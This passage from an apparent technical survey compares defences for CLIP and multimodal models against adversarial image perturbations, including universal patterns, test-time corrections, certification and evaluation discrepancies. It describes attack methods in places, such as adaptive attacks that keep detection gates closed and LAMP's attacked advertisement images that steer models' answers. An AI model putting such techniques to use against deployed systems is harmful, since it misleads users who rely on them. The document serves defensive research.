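ΔCLIP made this practical by using small images for nearly nine tenths of its training samples. It processed about 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two PGD steps each, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and then 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. The run still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

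On ImageNet, ΔCLIP correctly classified 74.8% of clean images and 60.0% of images attacked at 4/255. TeCoA reached 74.9% and 42.5%, and FARE reached 70.8% and 35.4%. The difference is larger on other datasets. On car models, ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE. EuroSAT is the exception, where ΔCLIP fell to 5.0%, below FARE's 11.1%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network than its rivals, takes larger images and learned from different web data with partly machine-written captions. The data alone could explain some of the result on cars. OpenCLIP, an undefended model trained on another web collection, reached 89.6% accuracy on clean car pictures, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model. These differences also weaken the claim that robustness reduced clean accuracy little or not at all. A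 fair test would compare ΔCLIP with an undefended network of the same size trained on the same data, which might well be more accurate than OpenAI's smaller model. Still, the 75-point difference on cars is hard to attribute to size and data alone, since undefended CLIP models of any size score close to zero under attack.

Wang and colleagues also built LLaVA models on the new encoder. Unlike FARE's encoder, ΔCLIP was not trained to match an original encoder's embeddings, so they had to train the rest of LLaVA to work with it. In another version, they also attacked the images during this training, choosing perturbations that made the model predict the wrong next word. The table gives caption scores on COCO.

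| Encoder in LLaVA | Training of the rest of LLaVA | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Ordinary | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | None after the swap | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | None after the swap | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| ΔCLIP | Ordinary | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| ΔCLIP | On images attacked at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Attacking the images while training the language model raises the score by about five points at 8/255 but lowers it by more than eleven on clean images. It helps more with questions about pictures, where accuracy at 8/255 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%. The same training with the original CLIP encoder made the model collapse completely.

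With both defences in place, the attack that forces the model to output a chosen sentence succeeded only 3.3% of the time at a perturbation budget of 16/255. At that budget, parts of the target sentence had begun to appear in the perturbations as visible lettering. Reading that lettering is not the kind of mistake that a small, invisible perturbation causes.

### Newer ways to fine-tune

Few groups can afford to pre-train a CLIP model, so most research is still on better ways to fine-tune one. PMG-AFT (PMG-FT in some papers) adds a penalty to TeCoA's loss when the model's class probabilities move away from those of the original CLIP. Much of the later work changes either this comparison with the original CLIP or the text that guides training.

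In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data. They argue that labelled classes are a poor match for a model that learned from captions, because the loss aligns every dog picture with the same sentence. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million image-text pairs from the web with the contrastive loss given above. It computes the perturbations for a batch jointly, since each image also serves as a wrong answer for the other captions.

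Web captions are noisy, and attacks on badly matched image-caption pairs can distort the embeddings. The full version therefore adds two penalties, one on changes in the image embeddings and one on changes in the probabilities computed from them. The table shows what each contributes, averaged over 14 datasets at 1/255.

| Version of AdvFLYP | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
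| Contrastive loss only | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| With the penalty on probabilities | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| With the penalty on embeddings | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| With both | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The penalty on embeddings mainly protects clean accuracy, and the one on probabilities mainly adds robustness. On ImageNet, AdvFLYP does worse than PMG-AFT under PGD, with 31.15% accuracy compared with 39.42%. But PMG-AFT was trained on ImageNet, and AdvFLYP leads by 0.3 to 1.5 points on four datasets that show ImageNet-type objects as drawings, sketches or unusual photographs. This supports the argument about overfitting, though the margins are small.

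Dong, Zhang and colleagues kept ImageNet but changed what the attacker aims at. They found that encoders fine-tuned by TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE were weak against attacks on broader categories, such as "bag" instead of "backpack", and that these attacks also reduced accuracy on the narrower categories. Their method trains against attacks at six levels of a class tree, from the original class up to very general ones, and gives less weight to the more general levels.

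To fit a tree into the embedding space, they use hyperbolic geometry, in which distances stretch towards the edge of a ball. With a radius of 1, a point at distance u from the centre on an ordinary ruler has a hyperbolic distance of

$$d = 2\,\text{artanh}(u)$$

A point halfway from the centre to the edge is 1.1 units from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.9 units away, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 units away. There is much more room near the edge, so the many specific classes go there and the few general ones near the centre. A perturbation computed at several levels has to cross boundaries with margins of different widths, and Dong, Zhang and colleagues expect this to make it more useful for training.

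At 1/255, their encoder kept 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack over 15 datasets, compared with 37.2% for FARE. AoS, a 2025 method that aligns whole subspaces of image and text embeddings, had already reached 42.2%, so the tree adds only half a percentage point to the best earlier result. But AoS needs ten times as many altered images and fifty times as many altered texts as the new method. The new method also adjusts the last layer of the text encoder, which TeCoA and FARE leave unchanged.

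Other work changes how training uses text. Xing and colleagues explain that *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces the class sentence with a fuller description that a generative model writes for each picture. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far an image's embedding may drift from the original, setting the limit for each image according to how the text encoder responds nearby. FARE, by contrast, penalises a drift of a given length equally in every direction, whether or not it changes the image's similarity to any useful sentence.

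Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, focus training on the images that are hardest for the model. They penalise differences between the model's prediction on an attacked image and the original model's prediction on the clean version, and multiply the penalty by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class under attack. An image with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8.

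### Why the published figures do not form a ranking

All these papers use TeCoA and FARE as baselines, so comparing their results for these two methods shows how much the tests differ. The next table gives average percentages. The averages from Dong, Zhang and colleagues and from Naghavian and Tavassolipour include the datasets used for fine-tuning, but the others exclude them.

| Tested by | Encoder and number of datasets | Attack and budget | Defence | Clean | Robust |
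|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 13 | Two APGD attacks, 4/255 | TeCoA | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| | | | FARE | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 9 | Two APGD attacks, 4/255 | TeCoA | 47.8 | 23.3 |
| | | | FARE | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| | ViT-H/14, 9 | Two APGD attacks, 4/255 | ΔCLIP | 73.0 | 56.3 |
| Dong, Zhang and colleagues | ViT-B/32, 15 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | TeCoA | 52.6 | 37.6 |
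| | | | FARE | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| | | | Class tree | 62.1 | 42.7 |
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32, 14 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| | | | FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| | | | AdvFLYP, full | 55.8 | 37.7 |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour | ViT-B/32, 15 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | TeCoA | 44.2 | 27.2 |
| | | | FARE | 60.4 | 20.3 |
| | | | Confidence weighting | 53.8 | 33.5 |

Figures at 1/255 and 4/255 are not comparable. AdvFLYP's basic version, which was trained only for the smaller budget, falls from 34.9% at 1/255 to 4.2% at 4/255. The choice of datasets also affects the averages. At 4/255, FARE averages 32.4% in one test and 23.8% in the other, but on the nine datasets they share, its averages are 25.1% and 23.8%.

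FARE's figures of 37.2% and 21.0% are harder to explain, because the attack, budget and type of encoder were the same. Some of the difference may come from training, since each group retrained the baselines. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* points out that even the name TeCoA covers different training recipes. The original used two PGD steps and ten passes through the data, while later versions use ten steps, two passes and a different optimiser, and perform better.

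But training cannot be the whole explanation, because undefended CLIP's results also differ between tests. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, it kept 10.6% accuracy in Dong, Zhang and colleagues' test with 20 PGD steps and only 0.8% in Xing and colleagues' test with ten. More steps should make the attack stronger, so something else in the evaluation must differ. One possibility is whether the attack perturbs the 32 by 32 image before or after it is enlarged, since the attacker has far fewer values to change before enlargement.

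FARE keeps 7 to 16 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA in all five tests. This is the only consistent finding about these two baselines. Which of them is more robust under attack varies from paper to paper. Each new method ranks first for robustness in its own inventors' test, and differences of a few points between the 2026 methods mean little when the baselines vary by 16.

The largest disagreement concerns TGA-ZSR, a method that trains the encoder to attend to the same image regions under attack as before. Xing and colleagues retrained it from the published code and measured 37.93% accuracy under PGD, the highest of any earlier method, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Its developers had reported 31.63% under AutoAttack, a figure that Naghavian and Tavassolipour repeat. The two models were trained on different data, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. A defence that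 withstands PGD but fails under AutoAttack usually has masked gradients, though an error in the retrained version or in either evaluation could also be responsible. Neither AutoAttack figure is reliable until someone tests both sets of weights with the same program.

### Defences that act when the image arrives

Fine-tuning changes the encoder for everyone who uses it. A test-time defence leaves the weights alone and does extra work on each incoming image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) turns the attacker's own method against the perturbation. Given an image x that may already contain an attack, it looks for a counter-perturbation

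$$\delta_{\text{ttc}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{ttc}}} \big\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big\|_2$$

and classifies x + δ_ttc. Nobody needs to look at the result, so the counter-perturbation can be larger than the attack. A budget of 4/255 significantly improved accuracy on attacked images. The formula pushes the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but does not say where it should go. If an attack has moved a dog picture to the cat region, moving away from cats could lead back to dogs or on to cars, so the method's success is an experimental result with no guarantee behind it.

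An attacker who knows about the defence would look for an image that CLIP misclassifies after the counter-perturbation, and could use BPDA to approximate the gradient. Accuracy on images attacked without the defence therefore measures robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. RobustBench's admission rules exclude defences of this kind.

Prompts can be tuned before deployment or at test time. In the first case, developers train the prompt on attacked images and then fix it, so standard white-box attacks can test the result. Training a prompt takes much less compute than training a whole encoder, but it protects less. In Dong, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, visual prompts trained with their method kept 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, about ten points less than full fine-tuning. Test-time tuning adjusts the prompt for each image, usually until the model gives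 the same confident answer for several cropped or flipped copies. An attacker who knows this has to include the adjustment in the attack and make the model give the same wrong answer for the copies.

Purification in embedding space leaves the pixels unchanged and moves the image's embedding towards those of ordinary images. Projecting the embedding onto the span of the class sentences' embeddings removes whatever those sentences cannot describe, but cannot by itself change the predicted class. The projection preserves the embedding's dot product with every class sentence, and the embedding's shorter length rescales every cosine similarity by the same factor, so the ranking of classes stays the same. A useful purifier must also discard some directions within that span or use knowledge of what clean embeddings look like. An attacker who knows about the purifier aims for an embedding that looks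 ordinary but belongs to the wrong class.

Augmentation-based correction makes several altered copies of the image and observes how the embedding moves. Su and Balogh's ATAC does this, and if the copies' embeddings all drift in similar directions, it treats the common direction as the one that reverses the attack. An attacker who knows the defense can use EOT if the alterations are random. Spectral rectification weakens or resets the spatial frequencies of the image that perturbations tend to disturb. This kind of filtering is usually differentiable, so an attacker can run PGD through it and move the perturbation into the frequencies that remain.

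All these corrections can also spoil clean images, so some defences add a gate. Noise-drift gating adds a little random noise to the image, measures how far the embedding moves, and applies the correction only if the movement is unusual for a clean image. Suppose a correction rescues 60% of attacked images but spoils 20% of clean ones, and the gate opens for 90% of attacked images and 10% of clean ones. If the gate's choices are unrelated to which images the correction helps or harms, the gated defence still rescues 54% of attacked images and spoils only 2% of clean ones. But an attacker who includes the drift in the attack's loss function can look for perturbations that keep the gate closed, so that CLIP receives the attacked images uncorrected.

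## Whether universal perturbations are harder to defend against

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most photographs. For the same model, norm and budget, universal perturbations are no harder to defend against than perturbations made for one image, because a model that withstands the best perturbation for each image also withstands every universal one. Any remaining argument that they are harder to defend against depends on the attacker's effort and opportunities. Some of the evidence that they are harder comes from attacks with several times the budget that the defences were trained for.

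### An inequality that counts against the claim

Let S be the set of perturbations that the budget allows. For any loss L,

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(x+\delta, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The left side is the largest average damage that one shared perturbation can do, and the right side is the largest that separately chosen perturbations can do. For any δ in S, a per-image attacker could use δ on every image, so the best perturbation for each image does at least as much damage to that image as δ does. Averaging over the images preserves this inequality, and because it holds for every δ in S, it also holds for the best universal perturbation.

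If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the inequality compares error rates, so robust accuracy against universal perturbations is at least as high as robust accuracy against per-image ones. An example with four images and two allowed perturbations shows why.

| Image | With δ₁ | With δ₂ | Better choice for this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | wrong |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong |
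| C | right | wrong | wrong |
| D | right | right | right |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A universal attacker must choose δ₁ or δ₂, each of which fools two images. A per-image attacker can use δ₁ on A and δ₂ on C, and fools three. The two attackers do equally well only if a single perturbation fools every image that can be fooled. Robustness to universal attacks doesn't imply per-image robustness. If δ₁ fooled only A and B, and δ₂ fooled only C and D, universal robust accuracy would still be 50%, but per-image robust accuracy would be zero.

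On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues was about 40 times as long as the shortest per-image one. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026), which itself presents universal attacks, describes per-image perturbations as generally more effective because they exploit weaknesses specific to each picture.

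The inequality is also useful for checking evaluations. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy under PGD but 45% under a single pattern of the same size applied to every image. PGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images, and the per-image robust accuracy is at most 45%.

The inequality does not cover attacks that transfer from a surrogate, because both of its sides use the victim's own loss, while a transfer attacker maximises the surrogate's loss. The strongest per-image perturbation on the surrogate may therefore do less damage to the victim than a universal one. Averaging over many images might help a universal perturbation transfer, because it removes details that matter for only one image. But Zhang and colleagues expect universal perturbations to be more prone to overfitting the surrogate. I know of no comparison that settles which effect is larger. Such a comparison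 would need the same surrogates, loss and budget for both kinds of perturbation.

### What the attacker gains

Huang and colleagues make the practical case for universal attacks, which is that one optimisation serves every picture.

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) time a universal attack on language models that take several pictures at once. The attack learns two universal patterns on one open model and adds them to two of the pictures. Learning the patterns took 48 GPU-hours, and applying them takes half a second per example. A per-image attack that they also timed took 600 seconds per example. On these figures, the universal attack takes less total time after 289 examples. For a million examples, it would take about eight days, compared with 19 years for the per-image attack.

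How much computation a universal pattern saves depends on the per-image attack it replaces. Ten PGD steps on CLIP's image encoder take about as much computation as 20 forward passes, so an attacker who has the encoder's weights saves little by using a universal pattern. Making a universal pattern can also take much less computation than it does in LAMP. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs in 229 to 675 seconds on a single GPU, depending on the settings.

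Universal perturbations may be useful to attackers more because they can be made before seeing the picture than because they save computation. A program that alters a live camera feed has a fraction of a second per frame, which is enough to add a stored pattern but not to run a long optimisation. Someone who posts a single picture has time to use the stronger per-image attack.

LAMP addresses a related limit on what the attacker knows. Someone who buys an advertisement on a web page doesn't know which other pictures a model will read alongside it. Ishmam and colleagues therefore add a "contagious" term to the loss, which rewards perturbations that make the model's internal representation of the untouched pictures and text draw more heavily on the attacked pictures. Another term makes the attack depend less on where the attacked pictures appear in the sequence.

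Universal perturbations transfer very well to new images and less well to new models. *One Perturbation is Enough*, the paper by Fang and colleagues that introduced C-PGC, tests its attack on ALBEF, a model that matches images with captions. The attack changes one word of the caption as well as the image. On Flickr30K photographs, it cut the model's success at finding captions by 90.1% when trained on Flickr30K and by 88.1% when trained on a different dataset, COCO.

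Zhang and colleagues' attack was less effective on models other than the one it was made on. Using only the image part of the attack, they made a perturbation on one CLIP model with a budget of 12/255. Its success rate at disrupting caption retrieval was 80% on that model but between 20% and 67% on six others.

Several of the advantages usually credited to universal attacks also belong to per-image attacks that use a surrogate.

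| Attack | Needs the picture first | Optimises for each picture | Queries the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image, by queries | Yes | Yes | Many times |
| Per-image, by transfer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Universal, by transfer | No | No | No |

### Defences that watch for repeated queries

Query attacks such as Square Attack may send a model thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. An operator can look for runs of near-identical pictures and block the account that sends them. Another defence adds random noise to each input, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a small change raised or lowered the model's score.

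Ishmam and colleagues tested LAMP against one defence of each kind, on a benchmark of 217 questions about sets of pictures. They define the success rate as the share of attacked examples that lead to a wrong answer.

| Defence | LAMP's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.43% |
| Random noise against query attacks | 70.23% |
| Blacklight, which detects query attacks | 69.21% |

The drops amount to about seven and nine questions, little more than sampling error. But neither defence addresses LAMP's method, because the attackers finished their patterns before sending anything to the defended system. There was no run of similar queries to detect and no score for the noise to obscure. A per-image perturbation made on a surrogate would avoid both defences in the same way. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of not querying the victim, which transfer attacks share in general.

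The success rates are also hard to interpret. Averaged over five benchmarks, LAMP succeeded 71.9% of the time on the model used to learn its patterns and 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, which it had never used, although attacks normally weaken when they transfer to another model. The most likely explanation is that the rate includes questions that Qwen-VL-Chat, the weaker model, would have got wrong without the attack. The paper also attributes the same two comparison results, 56.33% and 20.21%, to one earlier attack in the main text and to X-Transfer in the appendix, so they cannot be used to rank attacks under these defences.

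### Recognising a pattern that stays the same

Reusing one universal perturbation δ saves the attacker work, but it also gives the defender a fixed pattern to look for. If the defender has a copy of δ, the simplest detector subtracts the average photograph from each incoming image and takes the dot product of the result with δ.

As a rough estimate, suppose δ changes each of the 150,528 values in a picture by 12 brightness steps, and ordinary photographs vary around their average by about 64 steps per value. The hidden pattern contributes 12² × 150,528, or about 21.7 million, to the sum. If pixels varied independently, the photograph itself would contribute a random amount of about 64 × 12 × √150,528, or 298,000, so the pattern's contribution is about 73 times as large. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so a pattern of broad light and dark patches would stand out less than this, but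 the estimate shows how much evidence of a pattern a large picture can contain.

Defenders can also recover a pattern they have never seen. Averaging 1,000 attacked photographs reduces the random variation from 64 steps to about two, while the shared pattern stays at 12. But if only one picture in a hundred is attacked, the pattern shrinks to 0.12 steps in the average, and the defender needs about 280,000 pictures before the random variation also falls to 0.12. Per-image perturbations leave no shared pattern to recover.

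Removing the pattern is riskier than detecting it. If the detector wrongly flags a clean photograph x, subtracting δ changes it to x − δ. Under the curvature explanation of universal perturbations, −δ should fool the model about as often as δ, so the subtraction could cause the model to misclassify the photograph.

Akhtar and colleagues (2018), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, train a network to restore attacked images before they reach an unchanged classifier. A separate detector uses the difference between the network's input and output to determine whether the classifier should receive the restored version. Training on many real and synthetic perturbations lets the defence cover others that resemble them.

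All these methods are weak against new patterns. The five perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made for GoogLeNet had cosine similarities of at most 0.1 with one another, so a detector built to match one would get at most a tenth as much signal from another. Computing a new pattern can take an attacker only minutes, judging by the training times above. A learned repair network may generalise better than a stored copy, but an attacker who has its weights can run PGD through the repair step and the classifier together to find a pattern that still fools the classifier after repair.

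As part of X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues published ready-made patterns that anyone can download and use without training their own. A defender can download the same files and block them, so the patterns that are easiest to use are also the easiest to stop. An attacker who makes a private pattern gives up some of the convenience that made universal attacks attractive.

### Cleaning the image

Defenders can use smoothing and purification without a copy of the pattern. *One Perturbation is Enough* tests several such methods against C-PGC. The table gives the share of caption-finding performance that the attack removed, first for ALBEF, the model the attackers used to make the perturbation, and then for a CLIP model they did not use.

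| Processing of the image | ALBEF | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 43.1% |
| Average smoothing | 29.1% | 43.0% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| JPEG compression | 59.3% | 41.3% |
| NRP, a trained purifier | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model | 64.3% | 78.1% |

On ALBEF, a simple blur removes about two thirds of the attack's effect, so this universal pattern is fairly fragile. On CLIP, the same blur has almost no effect. The replaced word in the caption probably explains much of the difference, since no image filter can undo it. In a similar attack by Zhang and colleagues on an unseen CLIP model, the changed word alone succeeded 41.5% of the time, the image pattern alone 28.3%, and both together 55.0%. Results for attacks that combine images and text can therefore make an image defence look less effective than it is.

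DiffPure appears to make results worse on CLIP. Fang and colleagues suggest that it also removes texture and meaning that retrieval needs. If so, the defence itself caused some of the 78.1%, and separating its damage from the attack's effect would require the retrieval score on purified clean images. The tests also favour the defender in one respect, because the attackers did not adapt the perturbation to the processing.

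### Training a network against universal perturbations

Standard adversarial training already covers universal perturbations, by the inequality. A defender who cares only about universal attacks can choose an easier objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big]$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with the maximum moved outside the average. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2020) keeps one δ throughout training and, for each batch, updates δ to raise the loss and the weights to lower it.

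The saving comes from the backward pass, which can continue to the pixels with almost no extra computation. In the most efficient version, one backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation δ, so a step takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. Ten-step PGD training takes nearly eight times as much.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) uses a compromise between the two objectives, dividing each batch into groups and computing one perturbation per group. A group of one image gives standard adversarial training, and larger groups move towards universal training. Merging two groups can only weaken the attacker, who must then use the same perturbation for both. The network therefore trains against weaker perturbations and can retain more clean accuracy.

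They found that standard adversarial training prevents universal perturbations more effectively than per-image ones. Universal patterns that still fooled the adversarially trained networks became clearly visible. This is direct evidence against the claim that universal attacks are harder to defend against, since the patterns were made for the defended network and were not old ones it had learned to ignore.

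Training on a stored set of patterns would give much weaker protection, because a network can learn to ignore those patterns and stay vulnerable to others. This is why the methods above keep updating the perturbation as the weights change. A single δ still represents only one attack at a time, so a sound test computes several new universal perturbations on the finished network, from different random starts.

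A network trained this way still has no guarantee against per-image attacks. In the four-image example, it could reach 50% universal robust accuracy, yet an attacker with time to tailor a perturbation to each picture could reduce its accuracy to 25% or less. To rely on this training, a developer would have to be confident that no attacker will see the picture first, which is rarely true of a system that accepts uploads.

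### Certifying against one shared perturbation

A robustness certificate for a single image covers all universal perturbations within the same radius, including undiscovered ones. But the share of images with certificates can understate robustness to universal perturbations, because the worst perturbation for one image may not change the classification of another.

Suppose the perturbation δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and a model's margin, which is positive when its answer is correct, is 0.5 − δ on image A and 0.5 + δ on image B. The model misclassifies A when δ exceeds 0.5 and B when δ falls below −0.5. Neither image can be certified individually for the whole range, so the per-image certified accuracy is zero. But a universal attack must apply the same δ to both images, and no single δ causes both errors, so a certificate that considers the images together can guarantee 50% accuracy.

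Zeng and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to neural networks in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. For each image in a batch, they compute a lower bound on the margin that is linear in δ:

$$m_i(x_i + \delta) \;\ge\; a_i \cdot \delta + b_i$$

They then look for the one δ that makes as many of these bounds negative as possible. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables (here, whether each image might be fooled) must be 0 or 1. If at most 30 of 100 images can have negative bounds, no universal perturbation within the budget can fool more than 30 of them. A statistical argument extends the result from a random batch to new images from the same source.

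An attacker gains nothing by making a new pattern, because the certificate covers every perturbation within the budget. However, the guarantee depends on linear bounds, which tend to become loose in deep networks. Loose bounds don't invalidate the certificate, but they can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful. The optimisation also becomes harder as the batch grows, because each image adds a yes-or-no variable.

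### Universal attacks on defended CLIP encoders

Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on two CLIP encoders fine-tuned at 2/255, one with FARE and one with TeCoA. The table gives the average share of clean accuracy lost across eight datasets. The last column shows the results for nine undefended encoders and the largest pool of surrogates.

| Universal attack | FARE | TeCoA | Undefended encoders |
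|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 12/255 | 13.4% | 6.6% | 75.6% |
| L2, length penalised | 58.3% | 27.0% | 89.7% |
| Patch, area penalised | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

The L-infinity result is strong evidence that ordinary defences work against universal perturbations. The attack used six times the perturbation budget the encoders were trained on. Even so, an encoder with 60% clean accuracy would be about 52% accurate under attack at FARE's loss rate, and about 56% at TeCoA's. The damage varied by dataset, with FARE losing 33.0% of its accuracy on traffic signs but only 5.9% on ImageNet, which was used to fine-tune it.

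Per-image attacks did far more harm to the same kind of encoder. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, they removed 69% of a FARE-trained encoder's clean accuracy at a budget of 4/255. That is about five times the share the universal attack removed, with a third of the budget. The datasets differ, and the per-image attackers had the encoder's weights, so universality accounts for only part of the gap.

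That difference in access is the main weakness of the X-Transfer test. None of its surrogate encoders had adversarial training, and perturbations made on ordinary networks transfer poorly to robust ones, as Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. FARE's weights are public, so an attacker could use them directly to make a universal perturbation. The 13.4% loss therefore measures how well the defence withstands an attacker who has not prepared for it.

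The patch result is weak evidence about universality and adversarial training. X-Transfer learns a mask with a value from 0 to 1 at each of the 50,176 pixel positions, where 1 means the patch completely hides the picture there. The loss includes a penalty for the total area covered. With the 64-encoder pool, this penalty is 0.00001 per fully covered pixel, so hiding the entire picture adds only about 0.5. The similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings starts at 1, so covering everything would still lower the sum of these two terms if it brought the similarity below about 0.5.

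Huang and colleagues set the penalty twice as high for the 32-encoder pool as for the larger pool, and the patch removed only 55.9% of undefended accuracy, compared with 96.0%. The additional surrogates, a larger patch, or both may explain the higher figure. The 96.0% success rate is hard to interpret without the patch's area, because no defence can help a model recognise an object that the patch has covered.

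The L2 attack is also limited only by a penalty. With the largest pool, a perturbation of length 30 adds 0.45 to the loss, so the pattern isn't guaranteed to stay near a standard budget. Even on undefended encoders, the L2 attack removes 89.7% of accuracy, compared with 75.6% for the L-infinity attack, but FARE's accuracy loss rises much more steeply, from 13.4% to 58.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to FARE's training against L-infinity perturbations alone. That is plausible because robustness under one norm gives only limited protection under another, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the norm from that of the perturbation's size.

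### Separating universality from the size of the budget

LAMP and the attack by Zhang and colleagues also use a budget of 12/255, while most CLIP defences train at 1/255 to 4/255. When such an attack succeeds, the larger budget may be the reason.

Suppose a universal perturbation at 12/255 moves a share q of the pixel values in the most harmful direction for a particular picture. Under the formula for disagreeing signs, its effect is proportional to 12(2q − 1), compared with 4 for a per-image attack at 4/255 that gets every sign right. The universal attack matches that per-image attack when q is 67%, and matches one at 1/255 when q is only 54%. With twelve times the budget, a universal perturbation can therefore do as much damage as a perfect per-image attack even if its signs are right only slightly more often than chance.

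A fair test would give both attackers the weights of the same defended encoder and compute universal and per-image perturbations on the same images, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 12/255. Comparing the two attacks at the same budget would isolate the effect of universality, and comparing one attack across budgets would isolate the effect of perturbation size. If the universal attack did more damage than the per-image attack at any budget, the per-image attack would have missed adversarial examples, and the researchers would need to run a stronger one.
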